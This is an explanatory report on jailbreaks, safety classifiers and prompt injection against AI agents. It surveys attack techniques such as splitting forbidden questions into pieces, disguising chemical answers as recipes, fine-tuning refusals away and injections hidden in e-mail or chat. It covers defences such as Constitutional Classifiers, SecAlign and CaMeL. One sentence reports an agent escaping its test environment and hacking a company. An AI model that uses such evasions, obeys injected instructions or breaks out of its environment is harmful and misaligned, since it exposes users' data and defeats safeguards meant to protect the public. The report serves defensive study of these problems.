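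Jailbreaks still somewhat reduce a model's performance on harder work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on a long project. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss when they argue that a model is safe, which seems right given how quickly the loss shrank from one model to the next.

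### Open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can add filters, ban users and fix a weakness after someone reports it. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model can avoid all of these measures, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the model's training.

In *Security Stress Test*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. None required machine-learning expertise, and they took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work.

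Someone had already posted the fastest jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any change. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. Anyone who used the jailbreak therefore had access to roughly the abilities of the best models of the previous summer. DeepSeek can train its next model to resist the attack, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

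Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four leading models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across a whole type of misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't by itself prevent jailbreaks. The comparison tested each company's safeguards as a whole, which may include filters, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to training.

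People who have a model's weights can train its refusals away instead of using a jailbreak. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples made an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. It had the same effect on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which customers could fine-tune through the companies' own services.

Researchers have proposed ways of training a model so that its refusals survive further training by an attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that tests of these defences usually give the attacker a fixed amount of training, while a real attacker can keep going. They found that the protection wears away when the training continues. Like tests that use a fixed list of prompts, tests that use a fixed amount of training don't measure how well a defence holds up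 against an attacker who goes beyond what the researchers tried.

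## Filters for weapons and hacking questions

Redwood's story generator used a separate classifier to catch one kind of harm. Most later projects tried to train the language model itself to refuse all kinds of harmful requests, and people kept finding ways around the training. In 2025 Anthropic went back to using a separate classifier, or filter, but put it around Claude, a general-purpose model. The filter checked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so people could still ask Claude about almost anything. Limiting the filter to a narrow set of harms while leaving the model general has produced the best results so far on models that the public can use.

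Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, narrowed the goal further by concentrating on universal jailbreaks. A person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. They would therefore need a method that reliably gets detailed, correct answers to most questions, and an occasional success would be of little use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all the answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The true figure could be much higher, because a real attacker can retry a step or look up the missing answer elsewhere.

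### Written rules and two filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the filters should block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allow questions about common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Listing the allowed topics reduces over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

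The developers turn these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless questions and answers and train the filters on the whole collection.

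When a new danger emerges, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The input filter checks the user's prompt and also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, since a coded answer could get past the output filter. The output filter scores the answer after every token. It is trained to predict from the beginning of a text whether the complete text will be harmful, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

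An attacker therefore has to get past the input filter, persuade Claude to comply, and obtain an answer that the output filter lets through. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer, using prompts from people who had attacked the system. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a version of Claude that had only refusal training, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. Even a version without refusal training gave harmful answers to just 16% of these prompts, probably because the attackers had reworded many requests until they no longer asked for anything very harmful.

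### Attacks on the first filters

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get Claude to answer all ten of a set of questions about weapons. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but it relied on a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. A real attacker could have used that error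 too, so testers need to attack the whole service as well as the classifier.

Many of the best reports exploited flaws in the scoring more than flaws in the filters. A language model graded each answer against a list of technical points that an unprotected model usually mentions. Some participants reworded a question until it was harmless, and others asked for answers long enough to cover many of the points. The prototype may therefore have been harder to exploit than the scores suggest.

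The first version was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The developers then built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed topics and rules that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. It blocked more than 95% of a set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, while Claude without filters blocked 14%.

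These results come from two different systems. The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours refused far too much. The second version refused little, but it faced only a fixed set of automated attacks. Fixed attacks had made many earlier defences look much stronger than they were.

### Reading the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around these filters, both found in further testing. An attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scattered through a computer program for example, and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer by renaming chemicals as food flavourings. A filter that checks only the answer may misclassify it as a recipe.

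Such tricks make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried the developers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

A single "exchange classifier" replaced the two filters. It checks the prompt, then each new part of the answer together with everything before it, because a disguised answer is much easier to recognise alongside the instructions for disguising it.

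Anthropic again paid people to attack both systems, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half. Four of the attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

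Fifteen weaknesses are a small sample. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the fifteen about a quarter of the time by chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because the filters largely determine how robust the whole system is.

### A cheap first stage

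The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old filters. To reduce this, the developers added a classifier about one-third the size that checks all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. The small classifier's false alarms do little harm, since the larger classifier makes the final decision. With other improvements, this two-stage version needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing power.

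The final version begins with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. The probe takes the activations that Claude has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Early spam filters did the same with words. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

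Training a probe is harder than running one, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the tokens unequal weight during training:

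weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), with the sum over all tokens s

Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word can't set off the filter. The formula gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then give the shared paragraph low scores and the text higher scores once the dangerous part begins.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of earlier attacks, a probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's less than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks.

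Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI who also worked on the attacks against KataGo, is more cautious in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. A probe depends on the same activations as the model it protects, so an attacker who can disguise those activations may defeat both the model's refusals and the probe. Bailey and colleagues showed that such disguises are possible by attacking other activation-based defences. The separate classifier gives some protection against this, but only for exchanges that the probe passes on to it.

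### How the four versions compare

| System | Computing power compared with the old filters | Serious weaknesses found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

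Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious weakness and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. The three newer systems together had eight serious weaknesses in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This combined result is harder to attribute to chance than the exchange classifier's result alone, though the questions and rewards changed between tests.

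Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the old filters refused only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own study. The big improvement is that the final version needs only 3.5% of the old filters' computing power, which makes it much easier to run on every conversation.

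Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody in the paid programme had found an attack on that version that answered all eight questions. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who they are and what tools they have, and the same caution applies to the results for the final version.

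The UK government's AI Security Institute has attacked models from most of the leading developers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by one of its researchers, compares two models released six months apart. The institute took about 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a public method, and more than seven hours for the later one. Davies credits this kind of improvement to targeted investment, such as adding separate classifiers. But the institute had still jailbroken every model it tested.

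### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests whether other companies have achieved similar protection. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. One presents the request as a gap to fill in a made-up technical manual. Others involve claiming professional authority, discouraging refusals, putting the text into code or asking a follow-up question. Few work alone, but they can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

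The researchers tested 1,500 combinations, all of them static attacks. A computer picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful purpose. The others asked for technical details without giving a purpose, and specialists had checked that these details had little legitimate use. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if at least half of the eight had worked. Attacks that also worked on at least half of the 24 were tried on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

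In July 2026, no attack met this standard on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations did far better. Of the 500, 385 worked universally in at least one domain on Grok, and 231 did on Gemini.

OpenAI's model held up as well as Anthropic's in this test, but this success did not automatically spread to other leading models, even though Anthropic had published its general method. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They recommend that other developers monitor a model's reasoning and activations as well as its inputs and outputs.

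Gleave suggests filtering the model's reasoning first. In FAR.AI's tests, a jailbroken model can usually disguise its answer, but it tends to discuss the harmful task in plain language while reasoning. A separate filter that reads the reasoning can then block the answer.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages. The researchers divided the cost of running the random search on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply total costs of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

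An average like this can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half work. Candidates that pass are tried on the remaining 95 of 103 requests. Suppose each query costs 2 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate, so testing the 50 candidates needed on average to find a universal one costs about $17.50. The formula gives a higher estimate if the successful candidates closely resemble each other, because the attacker is in effect looking for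 a single idea.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Above $14,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Above $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Above $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | Above $14,200 |

The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the measure used. For Grok's cyber safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates $24 using the simple average and $206 for a single attacker. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

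"Above $14,200" means that the search found nothing. The figure comes from a standard statistical rule: if 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The rule covers only candidates of the same kind, so it can't be used to estimate what an attacker with a better method would pay.

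Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which work better, because refining prompts repeatedly for so many requests would have cost too much. One adaptive attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was the strongest in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Gleave says that with enough effort FAR.AI can still find universal jailbreaks for all these models, though this takes a determined expert weeks for the best-protected models, compared with hours for open-weight ones. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

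### Why biology is different

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, although both had many in the other four domains. Grok's developer eliminated all ten of the previous version's biology jailbreaks, but the number in each of the other domains stayed about the same or rose. Davies found a similar difference in 2025, when jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

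FAR.AI's scoring could explain part of this result. In a comparison with human reviewers, its automated judge missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of successes for every attack, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the miss rate must vary between attacks, because the judge still found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where it missed 27% of successes, and it passed ten biology attacks on the older Grok. The improvement in biology is probably real, though the reported count of zero may be too low.

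According to Gleave, biology came first largely because developers chose to start there. Their early safety commitments focused on biological weapons, and a good set of safeguards takes about a year of testing and repair. Other weapons may simply have been a lower priority.

Biology may also have a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless questions. Specialists have sorted biological topics into levels of risk, and developers can use those levels to write rules. In chemistry, international treaties publicly list the banned weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, and much of that overlaps with ordinary industrial chemistry. Harmful and harmless questions are even harder to separate in hacking. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is much like writing a legitimate driver for an operating system.

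The experts who checked FAR.AI's requests largely agreed on which biology requests were clearly harmful and disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, which is some evidence for this explanation. But they also agreed about radiological and nuclear requests, and both Grok and Gemini were easy to jailbreak there. A clear boundary therefore doesn't protect a model if nobody has built the safeguards. Models can also be protected where the boundary is blurred, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks in all five domains.

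Lessons from biology filters can help in other domains, because the same software for generating examples, training classifiers and running them efficiently should work with a different set of rules. But someone still has to write those rules, decide which work counts as harmless, and test the filters against people trying to break them. Grok's results show that protection can improve in one domain and lag in others that don't get the same attention.

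### Harmless questions and dual use

A developer can make a filter harder to beat by blocking more harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, and the service classified this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Filtering this broadly makes it hard for an attacker to find wording that is both useful and allowed, but it also makes the model worse for students, brewers and biologists.

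The leaderboard can't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, because it contains only harmful ones. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score in that domain. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques.

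An average refusal rate can also hide how unevenly refusals affect users. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and some of the blocked queries may have been harmful. But most people rarely ask about anything close to what the filter blocks, while a chemist may do so every day, so a filter with a low average can still be a serious nuisance to people with good reasons to ask. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

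Wide margins are least practical for hacking questions, because AI developers earn much of their money from programming tools and security staff need to find and test weaknesses before criminals do. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave recalls that the investigators had to use an open-weight model for part of their work, because the filters on closed models blocked their requests for help analysing the attack.

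A better classifier can't fully solve this dual-use problem. If a defender and a criminal send identical requests for code, no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart. Developers can give approved users access to a less restricted model, but this requires checking who people are and what they do. Gleave expects developers to keep wide margins in areas that earn them little and to offer such access to the few people who need it. In areas such as programming, where a wide margin would drive away paying customers, they will have to make the filters more precise.

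Gleave, who doubted for most of a decade that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, now thinks defenders have the advantage against requests for long, detailed help with harmful tasks. The main exception is dual-use requests, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

### Newer models

Companies have released several new models since FAR.AI's July tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models with both single messages and longer conversations, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon shows no sign of the gap between biology and chemistry that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two sets of tests differ too much to show that Google has closed it.

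Gray Swan's percentages are for a single attempt, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. At 5.7%, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.4%, the chance would be about 25%. One success is still far from a universal jailbreak, which has to work on most questions in a domain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the whole industry to develop new models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, and he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also revealed a training delay at Anthropic. Filters for future models will probably face stronger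 attacks. A more capable model is worth more to an attacker, and Gleave expects people to work harder to break each new generation, so a filter that takes an expert weeks to defeat may be adequate for one model but too weak for the next.

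## AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an e-mail account, a web browser or a bank's payment system. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's e-mail, and one message proposes a meeting at ten o'clock but also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the sender. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. A person would find the instruction odd and ignore it, but the agent may follow it, and a user who sees only the summary may never find out.

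The model can make this mistake because nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and untrusted text. Markers show where the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's message begin, but the model has learned what they mean only from examples. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer that gives every program it runs, including a stranger's, full control of the machine.

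It is much easier to check whether a prompt injection succeeded than whether a jailbreak did. If the injection tells an assistant to send an e-mail, a program can check the outbox, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Prompt injection therefore often has an exact definition of failure, as Go does. But the rules of Go limit an attacker to legal moves, while an injection can be any text in any message, web page or file that the agent reads.

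### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test built around such checks. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill described in a file. The attacker has 27 goals, such as getting the agent to e-mail a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

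The injection is in text the agent must read for its task. After each run, one function checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
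|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Command R+ looks very secure, but it failed at most tasks, and a model that can't complete the user's task often can't complete the attacker's either.

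Attack success also depended on the setting. Against GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mail out the user's personal details, never succeeded. The agent often did only one, which the exact check counts as a failed attack even though either action would harm the user.

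These results come from one standard injection, with the names of the user and the model filled in. Debenedetti and colleagues intended for other researchers to add adaptive attacks.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can try to teach a model whose instructions count. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that a tool returns. A model shouldn't ignore every lower-ranked instruction. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, but it should not obey a customer who tells it to sell a car for a dollar. The team therefore created two kinds of training examples:

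- For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

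On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had left out of training. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The team simplified the problem for web pages and other tool results by treating every instruction in them as one to ignore. They expected that powerful attacks would probably still work. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a later method that extends the ranking to five levels.

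Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models to ignore embedded instructions altogether. An earlier method, StruQ, had rewarded the model only for answering the real request. A language model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so making one of them more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. SecAlign works on both at once. Each training input x contains a real instruction and some data, with an instruction from another example inserted into the data. The good answer y₁ responds to the real instruction, and the bad answer y₂ responds to the inserted one. Training minimises

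loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the developers know which instruction they inserted.

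The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time against two chat models with this training, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. But the attacks only tried to make the models print a particular word, and the models had no tools.

The method worked badly on agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always placed the inserted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing.

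The team then put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data and used the model's own answers as training examples. The new version completed 84.5% of the tasks, and its attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the original model. The jump in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, which had often got stuck in loops or failed to call a tool. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more typical. Its completion rate fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

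These results are against fixed attacks. On a different test, an adaptive attack that used the model's gradients succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended Llama model, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded even more often. The Meta-SecAlign team concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

Their tests of commercial models show that a model can resist attacks on one benchmark and still do badly on another. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but in 52.6% of cases on SEP, which tests whether a model obeys instructions inside text it is supposed to process. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. Answering a stray question is less serious than sending money to a stranger, so developers may have good reasons to concentrate on agents. But the models evidently haven't learned a general distinction between instructions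 and data.

### CaMeL

Another approach is to accept that a model will sometimes obey an injection and limit what can happen when it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind and other institutions, does this with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models and let only one read untrusted text.

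Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at three:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the contents of the channel without showing them to the planning model.
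3. A reading model, which has no tools, looks through the stored messages and returns Bob's address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, a rule that the developer wrote in advance looks at the tags and allows or refuses the call.

An injection posted in the channel might tell the agent to delete the user's files, but the agent won't do so, because the program has no step that deletes files. The injection might still trick the reading model into returning a stranger's address. The tags and rules deal with this danger. For example, a rule can block the agent from sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

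*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first protection control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. Like a mathematical certificate, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds however much the attacker writes, which avoids the difficulty of defining a small change to a text.

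*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show why an agent needs the tags as well as the two models. Without tags, an injection can make the reading model copy a user's private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, the interpreter blocks the reply, whatever the reading model does. The proofs also show that an attacker who can see the contents of blocked calls may still learn something about the notes.

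CaMeL doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, an injection in one hotel's listing can still make the reading model choose that hotel. The agent would then give bad advice even though it made exactly the tool calls the user wanted.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee also depends on the software that tracks the tags. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL tags the variable when the program changes it but not when the program skips the change, so an unchanged, untagged variable can reveal that the condition was false. They also built an alternative whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

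Connecting several CaMeL agents creates another security gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to read a database of job applicants, another to send messages, and a third to coordinate them. The coordinating agent did not obey an injection in the database, but it included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injection and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

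The team fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0.0% with the fix. Separate protection stops most of these attacks but no longer guarantees that they fail.

### What CaMeL costs

Reports differ on how much usefulness CaMeL gives up. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper introduces, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. The figure of 29 may understate what CaMeL can do, because a competitor carried out the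 rerun and used an adapted version of it.

The rules in step 5 may explain part of the disagreement. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with the rules on. Without them, the agent keeps its fixed plan but loses its protection against misuse of data. A completion rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which rules were active.

CaMeL also needs more computation. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

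The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally look at the screen before every step, but CaMeL's planning model must never see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs had about 40 branches on average, versus about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without the restriction.

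Foerster and colleagues switched the data rules off, partly because they don't suit clicks. A rule can examine an e-mail's recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. An attacker could therefore still use a misleading button to steer the agent into a branch already in the plan. The team tested extra checks on what the agent saw, which make such attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out.

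### Attack rates in 2026

Most agents in use have no guarantee like CaMeL's and rely on model training and added safeguards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested 13 models against these attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and could see the agent's response to each one, so they could adapt their attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took a harmful action and hid it from the user.

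The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded on average 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that used a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that people were running out of attacks.

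The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could place text in only one spot and had only one turn to influence the agent.

Attacks that had beaten the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were the most reusable, working 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks taken from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers should also restrict what agents can do, because the models seem to share weaknesses that training hasn't removed.

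Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives results for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures in February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 later that year.

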